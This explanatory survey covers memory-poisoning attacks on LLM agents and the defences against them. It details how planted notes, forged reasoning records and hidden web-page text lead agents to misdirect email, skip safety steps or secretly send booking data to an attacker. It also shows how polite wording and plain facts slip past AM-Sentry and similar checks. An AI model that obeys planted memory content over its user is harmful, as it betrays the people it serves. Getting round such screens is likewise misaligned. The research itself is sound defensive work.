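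Each case has background notes, planted text and a later request, with one correct answer and one the attacker wants. The planted text arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. The researchers ran each request with and without the planted text. A simple search picked the three notes that shared the most words with the request, and the model answered in one short response. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three memory designs, which stored whole passages, separate facts, or passages together with summaries.

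The models answered 94.40% of requests correctly without planted text. When text was planted and there was no defence, 62.55% of answers matched what the attacker wanted. This rate was lowest for GPT-4o, at 54.67%, and highest for GPT-5, at 66.87%, so more capable models were not safer. Memory design made a modest difference, with corruption in 67.91% of cases when the memory stored whole passages and 56.58% when it stored separate facts. This is probably because splitting up a passage can separate the harmful part from the words that the search matches.

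The table shows the share of corrupted answers with some of the defences that the researchers tried.

| Defence | All cases | Direct | Combined | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Write-time consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Judging model at write time | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Memory sanitising | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
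| Ranking less trusted sources lower in searches | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Best combination | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check removed about nine tenths of the direct corruption, but only 56% of the combined and 64% of the dormant corruption. It compares each new note with trusted notes already in the store and computes

risk = 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*

where *a* measures how much the wording overlaps, *s* indicates a conflicting detail such as a different email address, and *u* indicates wording that announces a change. The check rejects a note if its risk is above 0.58.

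Note (c) gives a different address (0.35) and announces a change (0.20), which brings its risk score to 0.55. Even a slight overlap with the note containing the colleague's old address puts that score over the limit. But a note saying only that the colleague has two mailboxes gives no conflicting address and announces no change, so its risk can't exceed 0.45. The instruction about the auditor may not conflict with anything in the store either.

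This check would reject a genuine change of address for the same reasons it rejects note (c), but the benchmark's main results don't show this problem. With the check in place, accuracy without planted text was still 93.71%, but those runs stored only background notes, which the check accepts automatically. In a separate test, the researchers rejected every new note. Corruption fell to 3.70%, but the models correctly answered only 2.20% of the requests that depended on a genuine update.

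The memory sanitising in the table follows the hospital study by Sunil and colleagues, described in the screening section. It removes instruction-like wording from each note, then scores what remains for signs of an injection and for the risk of overwriting an existing memory. This cut corruption by more than half, but 27.27% of the answers still matched the attacker's aim. Removing suspicious wording does little against a note that reads like an ordinary office rule.

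The judging model left less dormant corruption than any other single defence. A judge can recognise that sending reports to an outsider is risky even if no stored note forbids it. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a current model might do better.

The best combination of defences used the consistency check, a filter for notes that look unusual compared with the store, and a rule that lowered the search ranking of notes from less trusted sources. By itself, the ranking rule did almost nothing against direct corruption but cut combined corruption by two thirds. A combined attack needs all its notes in the context, and lowering one note's rank can push that note out of the top three. For the same reason, combined corruption rose sharply when the search returned more notes. Dash and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which generous writing and retrieval policies help agents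 with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities.

The true corruption rates may be somewhat lower than these figures. A program scored the answers by matching words. When two people checked a sample of 800, they confirmed 193 of the answers it had marked as corrupted but judged another 63 ambiguous. But the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, and an attacker who knew which defence was in use could probably corrupt more answers.

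### What changes when a planted note is removed

The researchers tested whether the planted notes caused the corrupted answers by removing the notes from the context and repeating the request with everything else unchanged. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the one the attacker wanted.

For direct corruption, removing the planted note halved the average score, from 0.532 to 0.266, and 95.7% of the corrupted answers became correct.

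With combined corruption, the researchers also measured whether the notes depended on each other. Take two planted notes that together produce a score of 0.9:

- Without the first note, the score is 0.3, a drop of 0.6.
- Without the second note, the score is also 0.3, another drop of 0.6.
- Without either, the score is 0.2, a drop of 0.7.

The interaction is the sum of the separate drops minus the joint drop, 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5. The positive result means each note depended on the other, since removing either one undid most of the attack. If the notes had worked independently, with drops of 0.35 each, the interaction would have been 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.7 = 0.

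In the experiment, the joint drop averaged 0.478 and the interaction averaged 0.176. For a pair of notes, this implies an average separate drop of (0.478 + 0.176) / 2 ≈ 0.33, about two thirds of the joint drop. A defence that catches one of the notes can therefore weaken the attack considerably. Removing all the notes corrected 88.9% of the corrupted answers.

For dormant corruption, the researchers compared requests that activated the planted note with ordinary ones. Removing the note lowered the score by 0.414 on requests that activated it and by about 0.17 on ordinary requests, a difference of 0.242. The notes were therefore not completely dormant. Removal corrected 92.2% of the corrupted answers to requests that activated the note.

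These experiments cover only cases in which the planted notes had reached the context. The researchers also traced where attacks stopped when a write-time defence was in place, averaging the results across defences. With direct corruption, the defences blocked 40.19% of cases at the start. In 25.79%, the note got past the defence, reached the context and moved the answer at least slightly towards the attacker's aim. With dormant corruption, the note influenced the answer in this way in 47.16% of cases.

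Combined attacks often failed at the search stage instead. In 38.59% of cases, the store accepted all the planted notes, but the search didn't return the full set. When the search returned all of them, the notes influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. An employee whose search missed some of the notes would be protected only by that omission, and a slightly different request might retrieve them all.

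### An attack on an office assistant

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, also from July 2026, tests an attack called GhostWriter on assistants that manage email and calendars. The paper illustrates it with an email that falsely says a colleague's address has changed, as in note (c). The attacker can send emails or calendar invitations but can't access the agent, the user's account or the memory store.

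The researchers explicitly assumed that the store was secure against outside tampering, through cryptography or some other form of isolation. Encryption was no obstacle, because the agent itself wrote the planted entry and later read it back in the normal way.

The researchers adapted five memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to office work and ran each on four models: Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V4. Each agent first built memories from a simulated working week. The researchers then planted text in 16 scenarios, made a harmless request related to it, and repeated every test five times.

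Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% activated, meaning the agent did what the attacker wanted. Most designs stored every entry. Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes lost the planted content, because they rewrite text before saving it.

ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples to learn from, so false facts in those records influenced it less. But it followed explicit commands from a standard prompt injection, taken from another benchmark, 92% of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

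Text phrased as a command was also much more effective than a fact or a polite request at making agents exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending an email without review. However, an attack like note (c) doesn't require the agent to break any rule, only to use the wrong address in a task the employee has requested. Polite wording was also much harder to detect. ChatGPT recognised only 6% of politely worded texts as injections, compared with 85% of the commands.

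The 60% applies to requests chosen to match the planted entry, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary week's work would activate one.

### False memories about the user

GhostWriter's tests used only requests related to the planted entry. *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, also tested unrelated ones. Its attack makes an assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a way of handling files. The screening section described how often assistants saved such preferences and beliefs. The researchers also planted instructions that affected later actions, such as where to upload files, and tested these in a simulated version of OpenClaw.

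They measured each stage separately. To test retrieval and use, they put the false memory in the store themselves, even for models that had rarely saved one. A separate model then selected the memories relevant to each request. The table covers memories meant to affect actions. Its use rates include only tests in which the false memory was in the context.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, related request | Used, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Used, unrelated request |
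|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

For GPT-5.5 and a related request, multiplying the three rates gives 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69, so the attack has about a 69% chance of working from start to finish. For an unrelated request, the chance is 0.915 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%. The false memory could therefore go unnoticed through weeks of unrelated work and then take effect in the first related task.

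Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memories, but still acted on 60% of them when they were in its context and related to the request. A model that detects a hostile instruction in a document may miss the same instruction when it appears as a short statement about the user. The researchers found that models used false memories most when the memories resembled helpful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model could then follow the memory and still appear to do what the user had asked.

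When several programs share a store, a more careful model may act on a false memory that a less careful one saved.

### How planted content spreads

An agent that acts on a planted entry may then record what it did. Yang and colleagues tracked this in MemoryDojo, using agents that started with an empty memory and worked through a series of tasks. After each task, the memory system processed a record of the request, the agent's actions and its answer. If the agent had followed the planted instruction, the new record could also contain that instruction.

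With A-Mem, planted content reached the context in 90% of later tasks. In 40% of those cases, at least some of it came from entries that the agent had created or rewritten after the original attack. That share rose to 63% when the researchers optimised the planted text for each memory system. They suggest that an instruction may look like an established practice when several entries repeat it.

*MemoryDojo* also shows that a planted entry can be stored without taking effect. Graphiti, a system that organises memory as a network of people and things, stored the planted text in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later tasks. Its search returns short statements about how things are related, and these often leave out the harmful part. Across the five systems, attackers achieved their aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% with optimised text.

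*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes a related loop, in which an agent records a harmful action as a success because nobody objected, then repeats it. Suppose the assistant sends a contract to the false address and records the delivery as successful. If the employee later finds and deletes note (c), the delivery record stays in the store and looks like evidence that the false address works.

### Demonstrations on commercial systems

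Researchers have shown that similar attacks work on real products. In a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how a document made Google's Gemini save false details about its user, including an age of 102.

Gemini normally didn't use its memory tool while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this with hidden text in a document that delayed the memory write until the user replied to Gemini's summary. Gemini then treated the write as something the user wanted. This kind of delay also worked well in Dash and colleagues' tests.

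Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of Rehberger's attack as low. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false entry.

Unit 42's attack on a travel-booking chatbot, also from 2025, was harder for the user to notice. The victim asked the chatbot to read a web page with hidden text. The text targeted the model call that summarises a session after it ends, so the chatbot's reply looked normal. The summary then carried the attacker's instructions into memory. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking and secretly sent the details to the attacker by including them in a web address that it opened.

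Amazon's service adds these summaries to the system instructions of every new session, so no search had to select the planted entry. Developers can keep memories for up to 365 days, so a planted entry can take effect months after it was stored.

Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks off. Amazon replied that its built-in protections address the problem, and Unit 42 agrees that they can stop this attack. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected agent, not that every agent on the service is vulnerable.

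Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack by hand on more recent products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in earlier tests, so these rates are not typical. They counted only whether the assistant saved the memory, not whether it later acted on it.

### Attempts in everyday use

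In all these demonstrations, the researchers attacked accounts or agents under their own control. Microsoft's February 2026 report on the promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons provides evidence that others are trying to plant memories. Its researchers found the prompts by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days.

Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and none involved criminal hackers. Some of the companies offered health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a package for adding such buttons to a website. The makers advertise these tools as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants.

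Clicking one of these buttons opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the company's text arrives as if the user had typed it. A policy of saving only what the user asks for might not block this text, and a system that records sources might give it the highest level of trust.

A stored recommendation can also become more dangerous over time. Microsoft points out that many of the recommended websites have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has stored a site as authoritative, it may also trust a hostile comment posted there months later, even if the company that planted the memory never intended this.

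Microsoft counted only attempts to plant memories, and the results of those attempts varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

The prompts Microsoft found were also the easiest kind to detect, because they all openly told the assistant to remember something or to treat a site as a trusted source. Microsoft recommends that security teams search links for such words, but that search would miss a false address written as an ordinary fact or a claim spread over several harmless emails. It is therefore hard to tell whether combined and dormant attacks are still confined to laboratories or are already in use but undetected.

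## Checking memories when they are read and limiting what they can cause

When the employee asks the assistant to send the contract, a check at that moment can use more information than the write-time screen could a week earlier: the task, the other notes the search returned, and the action the assistant proposes to take. A new address is unremarkable among a hundred contacts, but the assistant has good reason to stop if it is about to send a contract to an address the employee has never used and an older note gives a different one.

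A later check can also examine planted notes together, which makes their combined effect easier to spot. Lin and colleagues point out that the best stage to stop a planted memory may not be the stage where it got in.

### The cost of checking at every retrieval

Checking a memory later helps only if the developer gives the check the extra evidence available by then. In his study of harmless conversations, Bhowmik also tested a screen where a model judged every retrieved memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, more than five times the rate at which the write-time model screen blocked conversation turns. Ten memories were retrieved for each question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one.

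An audit of 50 dropped memories found that only 2 contained anything to justify dropping them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. Only three of those losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Overall accuracy didn't detectably change, though the test could have missed a fall of two or three percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem. Bhowmik suggests giving the screen the question and the original passage, but did not test this.

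A write-time screen checks each entry once, while a retrieval screen checks it every time it is retrieved and can repeat the same mistake. Bhowmik's retrieval screen added 3.0% to the agent's token use, twice as much as the write-time screen. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its write-time check takes about 2 milliseconds per entry, whereas a check that compares retrieved memories with each other delays every request, and the delay grows with the number of memories.

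### AM-Sentry's saving policies

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, which introduced the GhostWriter attack on office assistants, also proposes a defence called AM-Sentry. It has three policies for saving memories, S1 to S3, in increasing order of strictness. Each can be used with or without a screen at retrieval, which makes six configurations.

S1 saves a candidate memory if a judging model rates it as likely to be useful later. S1 has no security check.

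Under S2, the judge gives the candidate four scores between 0 and 1, for its origin, trustworthiness, type and utility. Ordinary code then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

S2 saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The table applies the published rule to three entries from an untrusted email, which has an origin score of 0.2. It assumes that the judge considers each entry essential (utility 1) but unreliable (trust 0). The figures are calculated from the rule, not measurements from the paper.

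| Entry | Type score | Usefulness | Vulnerability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact information, such as note (c) | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Saved |
| Workflow | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Saved |
| Instruction | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | Rejected |

S2 therefore blocks an instruction from a stranger but saves the stranger's false address. The address is far from being blocked, because contact information never scores above 0.1 for vulnerability, whatever its source. A plain fact always scores zero. If the same instruction came from a client's email, with an origin score of 0.5, it would score 0.50 and pass.

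S3 gives each entry seven scores from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 on the first, which measures whether the entry could do harm, for example by redirecting messages. A competent judge should reject note (c) on this score, but it would have to reject a genuine change of address for the same reason.

This first test matters because the rest of the checklist is lenient. S3 averages the scores for sensitivity and source, averages the four remaining scores, and combines the two results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A note passes if its total is at least 0.4. Suppose the judge misses the danger in note (c) and gives it 1 for sensitivity, 0 for source, 0.5 for contradicting an older note, 1 for containing no instruction, 0 for verifiability and 1 for likely future use. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.55, so the note passes. It is then stored unless a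 second judge, which looks for signs that someone manipulated the first, rejects it.

### AM-Sentry's screen and its results

When the agent retrieves memories, another judging model compares each one with the current request. It drops any memory that is irrelevant, gives orders, contradicts trusted information, or makes an unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. It should drop note (c) for making such a claim, and also for contradiction if the search returns the colleague's old address. The model can still use S2's source label, even though the label did not keep the note out of the store.

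The researchers tested AM-Sentry against politely worded GhostWriter attacks, which were the hardest to detect. The agents ran on the same four models as in the attack tests. To measure usefulness, the researchers asked the agents to recall facts and carry out tasks from a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. The usefulness results below are for the A-Mem memory design. "Similarity" measures how closely answers matched a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

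| Configuration | Attack result | Usefulness compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Saved nearly all planted entries with Gemini, about 97% with GPT and about 80% with DeepSeek | Fewer correct tool calls with GPT; Llama rejected many legitimate entries |
| S2 | Saved 70% to 84% with Gemini and at least 71% with GPT; little change with DeepSeek | Answers sometimes rated better |
| S3 | Saved 15% on average, but 77% with Llama | Similarity slightly lower |
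| S1 and screen | Much better protection than S1 alone | Similarity down by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models |
| S2 and screen | About the same as S1 and screen | Similarity down by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models |
| S3 and screen | Under 12% of attacks succeeded on average; 20% with Llama | Similarity down by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models |

The first three rows count entries that reached the store, while the last three count attacks that changed what the agent did. Without a defence, about 60% of GhostWriter's attacks took effect. If the same share of the 15% of entries that S3 let through had taken effect, S3 alone would have limited successful attacks to about 9%. The screen may therefore add little to S3 on the more capable models, though it clearly helps the weaker policies and Llama.

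Most agents lost little usefulness, but ExpeL, which learns from records of past tasks, tended to do worse under stricter policies. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and did not adapt the attacks to AM-Sentry. For example, an attacker who knew about S2 could present an instruction as a workflow.

### A-MemGuard's comparison of memories

Some memories are harmful only in a particular situation. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a memory that tells an agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails. It sounds sensible until a phishing email arrives. Their defence looks for such memories by comparing the conclusions that different memories lead to:

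1. The search returns several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. For each one, the model writes out how it would reason from that memory to an answer.
3. The software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them.
4. It compares the chains and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others.

A-MemGuard keeps the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons. If it finds a similar one, the agent has to reconsider. This is meant to prevent a bad decision from becoming a precedent for the next one.

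The conference abstract of *A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) says the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure describes the retrieval stage of one test, in which attackers had planted records in the memory of a health-records agent and success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Success at making the agent do what the attacker wanted fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. On a question-answering agent, this final success rate fell much less, in one case only from 48% to 43%.

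The change in the health-records agent's accuracy on ordinary requests ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12. More memories made the comparison more reliable. In one configuration, 42% of attacks succeeded when the search returned two memories and 4% when it returned eight. But each memory requires its own line of reasoning, so eight memories take about four times as much work as two.

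Removing the lessons hardly affected the attacks, whose success rate rose from 36% to 41%. Surprisingly, it reduced accuracy on ordinary requests from 64% to 38%.

### Where the comparison fails

*When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that comparing lines of reasoning doesn't work for memories that are simply facts. Suppose the search for the colleague's address returns note (c) along with notes giving the old address, the project deadline and the format of contracts. The deadline and the format are irrelevant to where the contract should go, so there is no majority between the two remaining notes, which give different addresses.

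Other researchers have tested A-MemGuard, with very different results. *SMSR* (2026) tested a simplified version that compares the agent's answer with one written without memory, and uses the memory-free answer if the two differ. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% under SMSR's own defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. But the planted text concerned the policies of an invented company, so the model couldn't have known the right answer without its memory. The check would probably also discard answers based on the company's genuine policies.

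A-MemGuard can raise many false alarms. When *MAFIA* (2026) ran its official code, A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the planted entries that the search returned, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that it blocked 8 of 10 legitimate policy documents and missed half of the planted ones. False alarms could also fill the store of lessons with sound reasoning, which the agent would then learn to avoid.

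*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard on DeepSeek V4 Flash against five ways of corrupting memory. The average attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of that improvement came from attacks that only change the order in which the agent processes genuine experiences, where the success rate fell from 57% to 21%. A-MemGuard made no difference when the attacker wrote false content directly into the memory.

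A-MemGuard still had the best average of the five defences in that study. A judging model reduced attack success to 57.5%, and Task Shield, which checks whether the agent's actions serve the user's request, reduced it to 54.3%. Three of the five attacks used only genuine records and changed which ones the agent kept, their order, or the situations they seemed to apply to. A check for false entries will find none in these attacks.

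### FARMA's forged reasoning

Comparing memories with each other relies on most of them being genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that removes this majority. It forges records of the agent's past reasoning, showing that the agent has already completed some safety check. It then adds more forged records that cite the earlier ones, until genuine records are in the minority.

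The attacker needs write access to the memory store, for example through a compromised plug-in or an insider's account. The sender of note (c) had much less access.

The table shows how often the forged records caused the agent to skip a safety step when it ran on GPT-4o mini, with 50 trials in each condition.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
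| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

On health records, FARMA also succeeded every time with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The health-records agent had to choose between importing data directly and checking it first, with only its memory to go on. The other two agents could see search results or product listings when deciding, which probably explains why the forged records misled them less often.

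SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, works mainly when an entry is written. Its most important layer checks for five signs of forgery, such as citing more past cases than the store contains or having an implausibly perfect record. Each sign can add at most 0.2 to an entry's score, and SENTINEL rejects entries that score above 0.5. Without this layer, the FARMA attack succeeded every time on health records. The other four layers, which include keyword filters and source labels, made no difference.

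SENTINEL takes less than a millisecond per entry and flagged none of 326 harmless reasoning records. However, it gave no significant protection in a preliminary test in which the attacker knew its patterns and paraphrased the forged records. It also wouldn't help with note (c), because the forgery check examines only entries that look like reasoning, and a new address doesn't look like reasoning.

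### When the judge believes the attacker

Many of these defences use a language model as a judge, so the model has to read the attacker's text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of such judges and found significant vulnerabilities, including attacks that make a judge choose the answer the attacker wants.

Text can change a judging model's verdict without giving it a command. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four attacks on judging models, and two of them worked through the content and context of the material. A filter that searches for commands would miss these two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the more robust judges, but attacks on them still succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may resist better.

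An attacker could make the change in note (c) sound more credible by adding that the IT department moved the colleague's mailbox over the weekend. This detail would give the judge nothing to verify. The guard model in the hospital study by Sunil and colleagues gave perfect scores to poisoned entries, apparently because it trusted plausible details of this kind.

AM-Sentry's second judge has some protection because it receives the first judge's scores and information about the source instead of the email. It might detect a suspiciously high trust score on a message from a stranger. But if the first judge accepted the story about the mailbox, the scores may look consistent.

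Another approach is to test what each retrieved entry does. Ahad and colleagues remove the entries one at a time, rerun the task, and see which removal stops the harm. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios and flagged no entry in 14 harmless ones. The test requires several reruns and works only after somebody has noticed the harm, but it could help an organisation avoid misidentifying the cause. When the researchers applied a published method for tracing agents' mistakes to 64 failures caused by planted documents, it attributed every failure to the model, and retraining the model would have left the documents in memory.

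### Treating memories as data

A developer can also limit the damage without knowing which entry is bad, for example by treating memories as information and never as instructions. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, marks everything retrieved from memory as data that the agent must not execute. But the language model still reads the marked text and can still follow an instruction in it.

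A program can do more by removing instructions before the model sees them. In Ahad and colleagues' version, the program labels outside documents when it stores them. When it retrieves them, it removes passages that tell the agent which data fields to include in a report. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. The label has to be stored with the document. A comparable system that kept its labels only for the current session lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

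The researchers acknowledge gaps in the method. An attacker can reword an instruction so that the patterns miss it, and a summary of an outside document may lose the label. Agents also can't apply this rule to saved skills, because those are supposed to be instructions.

Note (c) causes harm even when the assistant treats it only as data, because it contains no instruction and the assistant is supposed to use stored addresses to send email.

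### Limiting the action

The developer can instead restrict what the assistant does with the address. The simplest way is to limit its permissions. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them can't deliver the contract to anyone, whatever its memory contains. A looser limit would let it send messages freely inside the company but require the employee's approval for outside addresses. Note (c) would then cause harm only if the employee approved the message or the attacker had an address inside the company.

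The mail tool should enforce such limits, since the assistant may not follow a rule in the prompt. Lin and colleagues cite research in which a prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions. If a planted memory leads the assistant to try sending a message it has no permission to send, the mail server will still reject it.

Louck's proposed rule, described in the section on signing, is more selective. If an untrusted memory supplied the recipient's address, the assistant can send the contract only after two independent trusted sources confirm the address or the employee approves that message.

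Note (c) came from outside and no trusted source confirms it, so the program would ask the employee, without having to decide whether the note is false. Louck used a computer to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system and found none in which an untrusted value caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. The guarantee assumes that the program labels every source correctly.

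The limit applies to the assistant's actions, not its answers. If the employee asks for the colleague's address, the assistant may still give the false one, along with its source. If the employee pastes that address into a request, it counts as the employee's own words and has full authority.

### Checking the address and asking the user

When the recipient is a colleague, the assistant could ignore remembered addresses and always use the one in the company directory. This adds one lookup per message and makes note (c) irrelevant. But if the colleague has changed addresses, the contract goes to the old one until somebody updates the directory.

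Clients and other outside contacts usually aren't in a company directory, and the assistant's own contact list is a poor substitute if it collects addresses from incoming mail. Louck requires two independent sources, such as an internal register and a confirmation from a bank, so that a single compromised source can't authorise an action. A small office may have only one reliable source for most addresses, so the user would have to make many of the decisions.

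How often the assistant has to ask depends on the rule. Suppose it sends 200 messages a month, 10 of them to addresses that came only from incoming mail. Asking about every message would interrupt the employee 200 times, mostly unnecessarily, instead of the 10 times needed to check only those addresses. The employee is more likely to read 10 requests carefully than 200. Louck suggests that developers can require more than two confirming sources for extra security, but this means asking the user more often.

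An approval should also apply only to what the employee saw. In Louck's system, each approval works once and records the tool, the exact value, the amount and the time. If the recipient changes after the employee approves the message, the approval becomes invalid.

For note (c), the request should show the old address, the new one and the email that announced the change. The employee can then check the change by calling the colleague on a number they already have, since a reply to the email would go to the attacker.
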